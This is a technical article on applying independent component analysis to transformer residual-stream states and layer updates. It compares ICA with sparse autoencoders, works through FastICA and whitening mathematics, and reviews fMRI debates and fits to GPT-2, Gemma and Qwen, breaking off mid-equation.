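# Independent component analysis of transformer layer updates and shared feature bases across layers

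## What a transformer layer adds, and what it means to decompose it

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a vector of numbers to each token position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds that update to the current vector. The vector leaving the last layer is therefore the sum of the initial vector and the updates from every layer.

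Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, want to split these vectors into parts that a person can name and check. Independent component analysis (ICA), a linear method older than the transformer, can split them by looking for directions along which the data are as non-Gaussian as possible. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied it to the running totals of three language models. Researchers have paid much less attention to what each layer adds, and to whether one set of directions would work for several layers.

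### The running sum

The vector kept at each token position is the residual stream. Its value after layer $l$ is the state $h_l$, a list of $d$ numbers. Inside a layer two sublayers run in turn. Attention gathers information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position on its own. If $a_l$ is the attention output and $m_l$ the MLP output, then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l .$$

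The MLP takes $h_{l-1} + a_l$ as its input, so $m_l$ depends on $a_l$ even though the two stand side by side in the sum. Together, $u_l = a_l + m_l$ is the layer update. Substituting the equation into itself, layer after layer, gives the final state of a model with $L$ layers as the token embedding $h_0$ plus every update:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l).$$

The idea of a shared channel to which every part of the model adds goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the unrolled sum in this form and leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The sum is still correct for models that normalise the inputs or outputs of the sublayers but not the running total, as long as $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the vectors actually added to the total. The omission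 matters more for tracing how one layer's addition changes the next layer's behaviour, because normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole state. For a fixed input, the survey treats normalisation as approximately a linear map with a single scaling factor.

An induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences, provides a concrete example of an update. Suppose a text has contained A B C and has just reached A B again. At the second B, the head attends to the earlier C and adds a vector that makes C more likely as the next token. That vector is one contribution to $a_l$ at the second B. It is added to a state that already contains what earlier layers put there, which may include the token's identity, its place in the document and the subject under discussion.

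Both terms of the update can be broken down further without any statistics. The attention output is a sum over heads. The MLP output is a sum over neurons, plus a constant, where each neuron contributes a fixed output vector multiplied by its current activation. If every neuron had a clear meaning, this sum would be enough to interpret $m_l$, and we wouldn't need another decomposition.

### State, update and weights

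An analyst can decompose the state, the update or the weights, but a result about one does not necessarily hold for the others.

The state shows what information is present at a given depth. The update shows what a layer changed. Suppose, for illustration, that a direction $r$ stands for "this text is about finance" and that the embedding of some token reads zero along it. Layer 3 adds 4 units, layers 4 to 8 add none, and layer 9 takes the 4 units away. Someone who examines states will find the finance direction present after six layers running. Someone who examines updates will find it twice, with opposite signs, and will know which layers to look at. The two views obey a simple rule, since for any fixed direction $r$

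$$r \cdot h_l = r \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} r \cdot u_k .$$

This follows from linear algebra, whatever $r$ means. But ICA may not find the same directions in states and updates, because it finds directions using the shape of a distribution, and the distribution of a sum can look quite different from the distributions of its terms. So the interpretable components that Liu and Han found in states are a reason to try ICA on updates, but they don't show that it will find interpretable components there.

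Some evidence suggests that what layers add can carry identifiable messages. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study of two language models, analysed a mechanism that selectively suppresses items in the context. It found that the models write features into low-rank (low-dimensional) subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there. Decomposing updates should be a good way to find such subspaces, although the study did not use ICA to find them.

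A layer's weights determine how it computes its update from its input. Two layers could add the same vector for different reasons, one because an attention head copied it from an earlier position and the other because an MLP neuron crossed its threshold. A decomposition of updates would describe both additions the same way. Describing the computation requires relating inputs to outputs, as in transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to predict a sublayer's output from its input. A decomposition of updates is therefore more specific than a list of what the state contains, but it does not explain how the layer computed the update.

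### Features, directions and superposition

All of these methods presuppose that the vectors have parts. The usual assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, on which a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi_i$ in the activation space and a state is roughly a weighted sum of such directions,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i ,$$

where $\alpha_i$ says how strongly feature $i$ is present for input $x$. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one, on which they serve for some concepts only. The weak version has a good deal behind it. Simple linear classifiers read many concepts off activations, and adding a single direction to the activations can shift a model's behaviour as intended. Against the strong version stand documented cases of features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several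 subspaces. The survey's verdict is that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings, and a linear method such as ICA inherits that limit.

We look for directions in the residual stream because no operation there singles out its individual coordinates. If we rotate the coordinates and adjust the weights to match, the model's computation stays the same, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of a state or an update to be more meaningful than any other direction. The hidden layer of an MLP is different because its nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives the individual axes a special role.

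Even MLP neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a one-layer transformer and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, are called polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. For example, a plane has room for only two orthogonal directions, but it can hold three directions 120 degrees apart, one for each of three features. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, projecting the vector onto the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. Discarding the negative values recovers the feature exactly. If the first two features are both active with strength 2, the projections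 are 1, 1 and −2, so the right features are recovered at half their true strength. If all three are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active at once. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more directions that are nearly orthogonal, so the interference is milder.

On this view, an adequate set of directions has to be overcomplete, meaning that it contains more directions than the space has dimensions. But standard ICA returns at most $d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space, so in the example of the plane it could recover at most two of the three features.

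The objection depends on superposition, which is still a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not establish it, because Bricken and colleagues showed that polysemanticity can arise without it. They considered a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, at an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, at a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features where there is no superposition, so the success of those methods does not establish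 it either.

### Sparse autoencoders

The standard response to superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent. It has an activation, which varies from token to token, and a decoder direction, which is fixed. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into latent activations $z$, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

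$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d .$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term punishes errors of reconstruction, the second punishes the total size of the latent activations, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. One would prefer to penalise the number of active latents directly, but that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow.

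Here is a toy case in three dimensions with five latents and no biases in the decoder. The first three decoder directions are the coordinate axes, the fourth is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the fifth is $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Let $x = (3.1, 4.2, 2.1)$, and suppose that the encoder, after the ReLU, returns $z = (0, 0, 2, 5, 0)$. Two latents are active, and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = 2\,(0,0,1) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 2).$$

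The squared error is $0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06$ and the latent activations sum to 7, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.76. The three axes could reconstruct $x$ exactly, but their activations would sum to 9.4 and the loss would be 0.94. Because of the penalty, the loss is lower for the two-latent reconstruction, even though it is slightly inaccurate.

The rebuilt vector falls short of the original in every coordinate. This is typical of this penalty, which pushes activations down even where a feature is present. Several later designs exist largely to remove the effect. Top-k SAEs, for instance, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents. The penalty also lets a network lower its loss without becoming any sparser, because it could halve every activation and double every decoder direction. SAE training usually prevents this by holding the decoder directions at unit length.

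Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries, with 512 to 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of their model. Other groups have since released SAEs for much larger open models, and anyone proposing ICA has to compare it with these public dictionaries.

### How to score a decomposition

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers fall back on indirect measures.

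Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the summed squared error to the summed squared distance of the activations from their mean. It is informative about SAEs, but a full set of $d$ linearly independent directions rebuilds every vector exactly and so has an explained variance of 1, whether or not the directions are meaningful. High explained variance is therefore no evidence in favour of a complete ICA basis.

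Recovered cross entropy asks whether the model still works when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. Cross entropy is the model's loss on predicting the next token. In the notation of *Shaped SAEs* (2026),

$$\text{CE recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{rec}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}},$$

with $CE_{\text{clean}}$ the loss of the untouched model, $CE_{\text{rec}}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $CE_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 3.0, 3.5 and 8.0, the score is 0.9. That sounds close to perfect, yet a rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.5 is a serious deterioration in a language model. The score also depends on where one measures it. Zeroing a state wipes out the whole running total at that point, while zeroing one layer's update leaves the rest of the sum in place and will normally do far less damage.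 The denominator is then much smaller, and the same absolute harm produces a much lower score. One should not set a figure for updates beside a figure for states as if they shared a scale.

An automated interpretability score replaces the human annotator with a language model. The model writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which texts in a new set will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

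Sparse probing tests how well a concept can be classified using only a few features. For example, to test the "World" category of a news dataset, one picks the $k$ features whose average activations differ most between World articles and the rest, trains a linear classifier on those features alone, and reports its accuracy on new articles. Accuracies from different papers may not be comparable because the tasks vary. *Shaped SAEs* uses 36 tasks from eight datasets, whereas *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes a version with five datasets.

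Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests features by intervening on them rather than by using them for prediction. Researchers train a classifier for each class, set the features most closely tied to one class to zero, and measure how much more that class's classifier degrades than the others. A high score means that a concept is captured by a few features that can be removed with little effect on other concepts. Liu and Han report TPP results for ICA but warn, based on Chanin's audit, that the measure is sensitive to benchmark settings and should not be relied on alone.

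Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs on their suite of measures. Gains on the usual proxies, such as better reconstruction at a given sparsity, did not reliably lead to better practical performance, so a single metric is hardly enough to judge a new decomposition.

ICA already has results for states on several of these measures. For updates, Liu and Han identify the remaining work as fitting ICA to MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual updates, and building bases that several layers share. This work would address whether ICA can split a layer update into parts that a person can interpret and that affect what the model does, and whether one set of parts can serve many layers or each layer needs its own.

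## How independent component analysis finds directions

ICA comes from signal processing, where the textbook problem has two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker. The engineer has to recover the voices without knowing the weights. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, write the general problem as

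$$x = As = \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i s_i ,$$

where $x$ holds $d$ measurements, $s$ holds $d$ unknown sources, and the unknown matrix $A$ mixes them. In a language model, $x$ would be the activation vector at one token, the column $a_i$ a direction in activation space, and $s_i$ the score of that direction at that token. This is the weighted sum of the linear representation hypothesis with a statistical assumption added. Across tokens, the sources must be independent, and at most one of them may have a Gaussian distribution.

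Two variables are independent if the value of one gives no information about the other. This is a stronger condition than zero correlation. For example, a pair of variables that takes the values $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ with equal probability has zero correlation, but the variables are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0.

Even unlimited data cannot determine the scale, sign or order of the sources. Doubling a source and halving its column gives the same $x$, so by convention every source has unit variance. Reversing the signs of a source and its column also leaves $x$ unchanged, as does renumbering the sources along with their columns. So a positive score does not by itself mean that a concept is present, and component 12 of one fit has no special relation to component 12 of another.

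### Centring and whitening

The first step is to subtract the mean. The second is whitening, a linear rescaling that leaves the data uncorrelated and with unit variance in every direction. Write the covariance matrix of the centred data as $V \Lambda V^\top$, with the eigenvectors in $V$ and the eigenvalues in the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$. Then

$$\tilde{x} = Kx, \qquad K = V \Lambda^{-1/2} V^\top ,$$

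has the identity matrix as its covariance.

Whitening does a good part of the work. The whitened data still follow a mixing model, $\tilde{x} = \tilde{A}s$ with $\tilde{A} = KA$. Because the sources are uncorrelated and have unit variance,

$$I = \mathbb{E}[\tilde{x}\tilde{x}^\top] = \tilde{A}\,\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]\,\tilde{A}^\top = \tilde{A}\tilde{A}^\top .$$

So $\tilde{A}$ is orthogonal, and ICA only has to find a rotation (up to a reflection). For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, this reduces the number of unknowns from 589,824 to 294,528.

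In two dimensions, two independent sources with uniform distributions fill a square. Mixing turns the square into a parallelogram, and whitening turns the parallelogram into a tilted square. ICA has to find the angle of the tilt. Correlations can't reveal this angle, because whitened data stay uncorrelated however they are rotated. If both sources were Gaussian, ICA couldn't find the angle, because the whitened data would form a round cloud. ICA can still handle a single Gaussian source, because the directions of the other sources determine its direction.

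### Why mixtures look Gaussian

By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends towards a Gaussian distribution under fairly general conditions. A mixture of sources is therefore usually closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves, so one can look for a source by searching for the least Gaussian projection of the data.

Kurtosis makes this exact. For a variable $y$ with mean zero,

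$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = \mathbb{E}[y^4] - 3\,(\mathbb{E}[y^2])^2 ,$$

which statisticians call the fourth cumulant. At unit variance it equals the excess kurtosis. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for heavy tails, and negative for flat distributions such as the uniform.

Fourth cumulants of independent variables add up. Let $p$ and $q$ be independent with mean zero. In the expansion of $(p+q)^4$, every term with an odd power averages to zero, which leaves

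$$\mathbb{E}[(p+q)^4] = \mathbb{E}[p^4] + 6\,\mathbb{E}[p^2]\,\mathbb{E}[q^2] + \mathbb{E}[q^4].$$

Three times the squared variance of $p+q$ contains the same cross term, $6\,\mathbb{E}[p^2]\,\mathbb{E}[q^2]$. Subtracting cancels it, so $\mathrm{kurt}(p+q) = \mathrm{kurt}(p) + \mathrm{kurt}(q)$. Multiplying a variable by $\alpha$ multiplies its kurtosis by $\alpha^4$. Hence, for a projection $y = \sum_i q_i s_i$ whose squared weights sum to 1,

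$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = \sum_i q_i^4\, \mathrm{kurt}(s_i).$$

Suppose a source is zero 95% of the time and otherwise $+c$ or $-c$ with equal probability. Unit variance requires $0.05\,c^2 = 1$, so $c^2 = 20$ and $c$ is about 4.5. The fourth moment is $0.05 \times 400 = 20$, and the excess kurtosis is $20 - 3 = 17$. An equal mixture of two such sources, at 45 degrees to both, gives each a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$, whose fourth power is $1/4$. The mixture's excess kurtosis is $17/4 + 17/4 = 8.5$, half that of either source.

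With 768 such sources, a direction chosen at random has a small weight on nearly all of them. The fourth powers of its weights sum on average to $3/(768+2)$, or about 0.004, so the projection's kurtosis is about 0.07. Its histogram would be very hard to distinguish from a Gaussian, even though every source is zero on 95% of the tokens. So random projections that look Gaussian are not evidence against sparse structure in the data.

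In the same formula, the squared weights sum to 1, so the fourth powers of the weights sum to at most 1. That sum equals 1 only if one weight is $\pm 1$ and the rest are zero. When the sources have equal positive kurtosis, the projection with the highest kurtosis is therefore one of the sources.

### The contrast and the FastICA step

A handful of extreme observations can determine kurtosis, which is a weakness in practice. If one activation vector in a million lies 60 standard deviations out along some direction, it adds $60^4/10^6$, or about 13, to the estimated kurtosis, nearly as much as a real source like the one above. Hyvärinen's early paper *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* showed that, in place of kurtosis, the search can optimise a measure (called a contrast) built from almost any error function, including functions that resist outliers.

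The usual choice is $G(y) = \log\cosh y$, which behaves like $y^2/2$ near zero and like $|y|$ further out. The outlier at 60 standard deviations now adds less than 0.0001 to the average. The justification for $G$ runs through negentropy, the amount by which the entropy of a variable falls short of that of a Gaussian with the same variance. Negentropy is zero only for a Gaussian, but it is hard to estimate from data. Hyvärinen and Oja approximate it, up to a constant factor, by

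$$J(y) \propto \big(\mathbb{E}[G(y)] - \mathbb{E}[G(\nu)]\big)^2 ,$$

where $\nu$ is a standard Gaussian variable.

The average of $\log\cosh$ is about 0.19 for the sparse source in the example, 0.24 for the 45-degree mixture, and 0.37 for a Gaussian. Finding heavy-tailed sources therefore means minimising this average. Liu and Han write their objective as a maximum of the same quantity, which taken literally would favour the wrong directions. This may be a slip, but it doesn't affect a FastICA fit, because the algorithm converges to both minima and maxima.

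FastICA is the algorithm most often used for the search. It starts from a random unit vector $w$ and repeats two operations on the whitened data:

$$w^{+} = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde{x}\, g(w^\top \tilde{x})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g'(w^\top \tilde{x})\big]\, w, \qquad w \leftarrow \frac{w^{+}}{\lVert w^{+}\rVert}.$$

Here $g$ is the derivative of $G$, so $g(y) = \tanh y$ and $g'(y) = 1 - \tanh^2 y$. The iteration stops when the old and new vectors point along the same line.

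The formula is a simplified Newton step. At an optimum under the constraint that $w$ has unit length, $\mathbb{E}[\tilde{x}\, g(w^\top \tilde{x})] = \beta w$ for some number $\beta$. Solving this by Newton's method requires inverting the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\tilde{x}\tilde{x}^\top g'(w^\top \tilde{x})] - \beta I$ at every step. Because the data are white, one can approximate the first term by $\mathbb{E}[g'(w^\top \tilde{x})]\,I$. This makes the matrix a multiple of the identity, so inverting it takes a single division. After some algebra, $\beta$ cancels, and the update has no step size to tune.

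The kurtosis contrast, with $g(y) = y^3$, shows why this converges so quickly. Each step replaces the weight $q_i$ on the true source $s_i$ with $\mathrm{kurt}(s_i)\, q_i^3$ and then rescales the vector. With two equally heavy-tailed sources and starting weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the second weight falls to 0.39, then 0.07, then 0.0004, so within three steps the vector points almost entirely along the first source. Real activations do not follow the model exactly, and convergence on them can be much slower.

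To find many components, an analyst runs the step on many vectors and keeps them from converging to the same source. The analyst can extract the components one at a time, removing from each new vector its overlap with the earlier ones, or update them all in parallel. Liu and Han use the parallel version, in which the vectors form the rows of a matrix $W$. After each step, the update $W \leftarrow (WW^\top)^{-1/2}W$ makes the rows orthogonal again without favouring any of them. Neither version is guaranteed to find the best rotation overall. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* lists local optima and sensitivity to noise among the practical difficulties of ICA.

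### Reading, writing and changes of coordinates

A fitted model contains two maps. The reading map $R = WK$ turns centred activations into scores. The writing map $D$ is the pseudo-inverse of $R$, and its columns are the directions along which the components add to the activation. The rows of $W$ are orthogonal, but the columns of $D$ usually are not, so projecting an activation onto a component's direction does not give that component's score.

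For example, suppose two components write along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with scores of 3 and 2. The activation is then $(4.2, 1.6)$. Projecting it onto the first direction gives 4.2 instead of 3, because the two directions overlap. Applying the first component's row of the reading map, $(1, -0.75)$, gives the correct score, $4.2 - 1.2 = 3$. $R$ is therefore the right matrix for detecting when a component is active, while $D$ is the right one for adding or removing it.

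ICA is also equivariant, meaning that applying an invertible linear map $B$ to the data transforms the directions by $B$ and leaves the scores unchanged. If $x = As$, then $y = Bx = (BA)s$, so the sources $s$ stay the same and each direction $a_i$ becomes $Ba_i$.

The fitted components behave in the same way. Let $K_x$ and $K_y$ whiten the two datasets, and let $Q = K_y B K_x^{-1}$, so that $K_y y = Q K_x x$. Both whitened datasets have the identity as covariance, and it follows that $QQ^\top = I$. Any rotation $W$ of the first dataset therefore has a counterpart $WQ^\top$ in the second with identical scores:

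$$WQ^\top K_y\, y = WQ^\top Q K_x\, x = W K_x\, x .$$

The contrast depends only on the scores, so the two searches have the same optima. The maps change to $R_y = R_x B^{-1}$ and $D_y = B D_x$.

An SAE lacks this property because its squared error depends on the units. If one direction is stretched tenfold, an error along it counts a hundred times as much, and training may find different latents. ICA would still find the same scores. If the activations at one layer were an exact invertible linear function of those at another, ICA fits at the two layers would also find the same scores, along different directions, which would be a reason to share scores between layers. However, equivariance does not justify carrying components over from states to updates, because a layer's update is not a linear function of the state it receives.

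Common preprocessing can also break equivariance. Liu and Han divide every activation vector by its length before whitening, to limit the influence of outliers. Equivariance still holds for rotations, which preserve length, but not for general linear maps, which change the lengths of different vectors by different factors. Discarding the directions of lowest variance, a common way to reduce noise, has a similar effect, because stretching the data can change which directions those are.

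### Where the model fails

Standard ICA can return at most $d$ components from $d$-dimensional data, because $W$ can have only $d$ orthogonal rows. It also cannot separate Gaussian sources from one another. If 500 of 768 dimensions held non-Gaussian sources and the rest held Gaussian noise, ICA could in principle find the 500, but the remaining 268 directions would be arbitrary. A fit that returns 768 components therefore does not show that the data have 768 meaningful parts.

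Independence is the most doubtful assumption for language models. Suppose that 5% of all tokens are in French text and 1% of all tokens are French articles, which occur only in French text. As on-off variables, these two features have a correlation of about 0.44. ICA returns uncorrelated scores, so it cannot return both features as they are, and at least one of its components will be a blend. Features that never occur together cause less trouble if they are rare. Two such features, each active on 5% of tokens, have a correlation of only $-0.05$.

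The directions ICA finds are still meaningful when its model is false. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that ICA is then a form of projection pursuit, an older technique that looks for projections with interesting distributions and treats the Gaussian as the least interesting. They also show that, for uncorrelated scores of unit variance, mutual information (a measure of dependence) equals a constant minus the sum of the scores' negentropies. Making the scores as non-Gaussian as possible therefore makes them as independent as a linear map allows, though they may still be quite dependent.

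### Independence or sparsity?

If ICA gives useful results even when its independence assumption is false, its success may depend on some other property of the data. Brain imaging researchers have debated this. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in many small volumes of the brain, and analysts use ICA to split the recordings into maps of activity. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) examined the two most popular algorithms, FastICA and InfoMax, which maximises the entropy of a neural network's outputs. They concluded that both work on fMRI because the maps are sparse.

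The simulations used two components on a grid of 100 by 100 points. Each component's values came from one distribution inside a rectangle and another outside it. Sliding one rectangle across the grid changed the dependence between the components without changing either one's distribution. With rectangles covering 15% and 20% of the grid, both algorithms failed in a case where the components were exactly independent, but succeeded once the rectangles no longer overlapped, even though the components were then dependent. With rectangles covering 4% and 5%, both succeeded at every position. However, over many repeated runs on the larger rectangles, FastICA did favor exact independence.

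An experiment with three volunteers supported the same conclusion. Each volunteer watched two flashing wedges in three layouts, only one of which was designed to make the brain responses independent within the visual region. Recovery was little or no better with that layout than with the other two. It mostly improved when the analysis covered more of the brain, so that the active patches filled a smaller share of the area analyzed.

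In their reply, *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) argued that the simulated sources were a poor match for the algorithms. A source in ICA is the whole map, including the background. For the medium and large rectangles, the combined distribution of rectangle and background values has two peaks and almost no excess kurtosis, whereas the versions of FastICA and InfoMax in question suit distributions with one peak and heavy tails. They drew new sources with the same distributions, making them independent in every case, and added a very large rectangle chosen for maximal kurtosis. They also ran ICA-EBM, which adapts to many shapes of distribution. The error in the table runs from 0 to 1, and values below 0.1 count as good.

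| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

FastICA did best on the very large rectangle, where almost every point is active and the source is hardly sparse by Daubechies and colleagues' definition. The reply also rebutted an example in which ICA had seemed to separate sparse Gaussian sources. Each source was actually a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, with excess kurtosis above 3.

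The reply seems right about why the algorithms failed, but it doesn't settle the whole dispute. When nearly every point is active, the background points are the rare ones. After centring, most values lie near zero and a few lie far away, which is sparsity in an ordinary sense. Calhoun and colleagues observe that the measure depends on the choice of origin, and that fMRI analysts normally centre their data. Because all their sources were independent, the new runs also cannot explain why InfoMax succeeded on dependent components after failing on other components with the same individual distributions. Calhoun and colleagues respond that ICA was already well known to separate some dependent sources.

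When applied to activations, FastICA tends to find directions along which values are usually near zero and occasionally large. These directions are good candidates for features, but a successful fit is not evidence that a language model's features are independent.

### Sparse coding and overcomplete ICA

ICA and sparse coding have similar objectives, which makes the dispute easier to understand. Sparse coding looks for a dictionary and activations that reconstruct the data with as little total activation as possible. Daubechies and colleagues derive this objective from the mixing model by assuming Gaussian noise and sources with density proportional to $e^{-\alpha|s|}$. The most probable sources then minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on $|s|$, the same kind of penalty that a basic SAE puts on its latents. ICA's $\log\cosh$ contrast is a smooth version of this penalty.

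Both methods need something to stop them from lowering the penalty by shrinking every score to zero. ICA uses a constraint:

$$\min_W \sum_{i}\sum_{j} g(W_j x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad WW^\top = I ,$$

where $g$ now stands for the penalty itself, such as $\log\cosh$, $i$ runs over the $m$ data points and $W_j$ is a row of $W$. Le, Karpenko and colleagues (2011), in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, replaced the constraint with a reconstruction error and called the result reconstruction ICA, or RICA:

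$$\min_W \; \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_i \lVert W^\top W x_i - x_i \rVert_2^2 + \sum_i \sum_j g(W_j x_i).$$

On whitened data, RICA becomes ordinary ICA as $\lambda$ grows without limit, provided that there are no more components than dimensions. The average of $\lVert Mx \rVert_2^2$ over white data is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. With $M = W^\top W - I$, the reconstruction error is therefore a penalty on how far $W^\top W$ is from the identity. Expanding the squares shows that this differs only by a constant from the same penalty on $WW^\top$. In the limit, the penalty becomes the hard constraint $WW^\top = I$.

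RICA is equivalent to an autoencoder with a linear activation function, no biases, the same weights for encoding and decoding, and the smooth penalty on its activations. It is also equivalent to sparse coding with the activations computed as $Wx$ and no limit on the length of the dictionary vectors. The SAEs that researchers train on language models instead have a nonlinear activation function, biases, usually separate encoder and decoder weights, and far more latents than dimensions. ICA and SAEs should therefore find related but not identical directions in the same activations.

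RICA can also learn more directions than dimensions, which the hard constraint rules out. Le and colleagues tested this on 20,000 image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. RICA learned six times as many features as dimensions in about an hour, while score matching, an earlier method for overcomplete ICA, took two days. RICA also tolerated data that were only roughly white, on which ordinary ICA produced noisy features. When there are more features than dimensions, some rows of $W$ may shrink to zero because a complete subset is enough for reconstruction, so the team had to constrain the rows' length.

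Adding directions does not by itself solve the problem of superposition, because RICA still computes its scores with a linear map. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, the scores along the three directions always sum to zero, so one score cannot be nonzero while the other two are zero. No linear map can isolate a single active feature in this example, but an SAE can because its ReLU sets the negative scores to zero.

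## Fitting independent components to the residual stream, and what they show

Some earlier applications of ICA to language used word embeddings, which represent each word with a single vector regardless of context. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering universal geometry in embeddings with ICA*, found that a few interpretable components describe each embedding, and that matching components appear in different languages. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test*, showed people and language models several words that score high on a component and one that doesn't, and asked them to find the odd one out. Musil and Mareček concluded that most components represent a semantic feature.

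Liu and Han similarly applied ICA to the token embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B Base, a small open model. They labelled one component "Royal", and both *king* and *queen* score high on it. *Queen* also scores high on "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q", while *king* scores on "Letter K" and on components for word form and common words. The well-known vector arithmetic in which king minus man plus woman is near queen treats the relation as a single displacement, whereas ICA splits it into several components. The split is also asymmetric, since *queen* and *actress* have a prominent gender component and *king* and *actor* do not.

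Token embeddings are only the start of the running sum. After the first layer, plain ICA becomes much harder to fit.

### From a million states to a set of components

Liu and Han fitted ICA to the states of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, one layer at a time. Each fit used the states at a million token positions in Pile-10k, a sample of 10,000 documents from a large text corpus. They divided every state by its length, subtracted the mean, whitened the result and ran parallel FastICA on a GPU. The first step is called row normalisation because the states are the rows of the data matrix. Standard ICA doesn't include it, but many fits fail without it.

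The trouble comes from a few tokens, often the first in a text, whose states are far longer than the rest. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a state 30 times the usual length. Its squared length is 900 times the usual, so these tokens account for nearly half of the total squared length in the data. If their states all point in roughly the same direction, whitening shrinks that direction until every ordinary token scores close to zero on it. Relatively small differences among the outliers are also large in absolute terms. A 10% deviation in an outlier is three times as long as an ordinary state, and it can lie along any direction.

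The $\log\cosh$ contrast only partly protects the fit from outliers. In the FastICA step, $\tanh(w^\top \tilde{x})$ never exceeds 1, but the step multiplies it by the whole vector $\tilde{x}$, whose length is unbounded, so one very long row can shift many components at once. Row normalisation gives every row length 1 before the fit, so an outlier counts for roughly as much as any other token.

Normalisation removes the length of each state from the data that ICA is fitted to. Suppose two tokens both carry 3 units along a finance direction, but one state has length 10 and the other has length 30. After normalisation, the first scores 0.3 and the second 0.1, so a score measures a share of the state rather than an amount. This may be a small loss, because each sublayer normalises its input and so also works mostly with shares. However, the length still determines how far a later update can turn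 the state, and a fit to normalised rows can't capture that. ICA Lens still lists how much of the geometry becomes simpler after normalisation as an open problem under *Future projects*.

### When a fit counts as finished

Convergence of a FastICA component is usually measured as one minus the absolute cosine between its old and new vectors. Liu and Han set the threshold at $10^{-4}$, which corresponds to a turn of about 0.8 degrees. The standard rule requires every component to pass, which is a strict condition with 768 components. If each had an independent 99.5% chance of converging in time, all of them would converge in only about 2% of fits.

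Some components have little reason to settle at all. If the whitened data are Gaussian, then for any direction $w$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde{x}\, g(w^\top \tilde{x})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[g'(w^\top \tilde{x})\big]\, w ,$$

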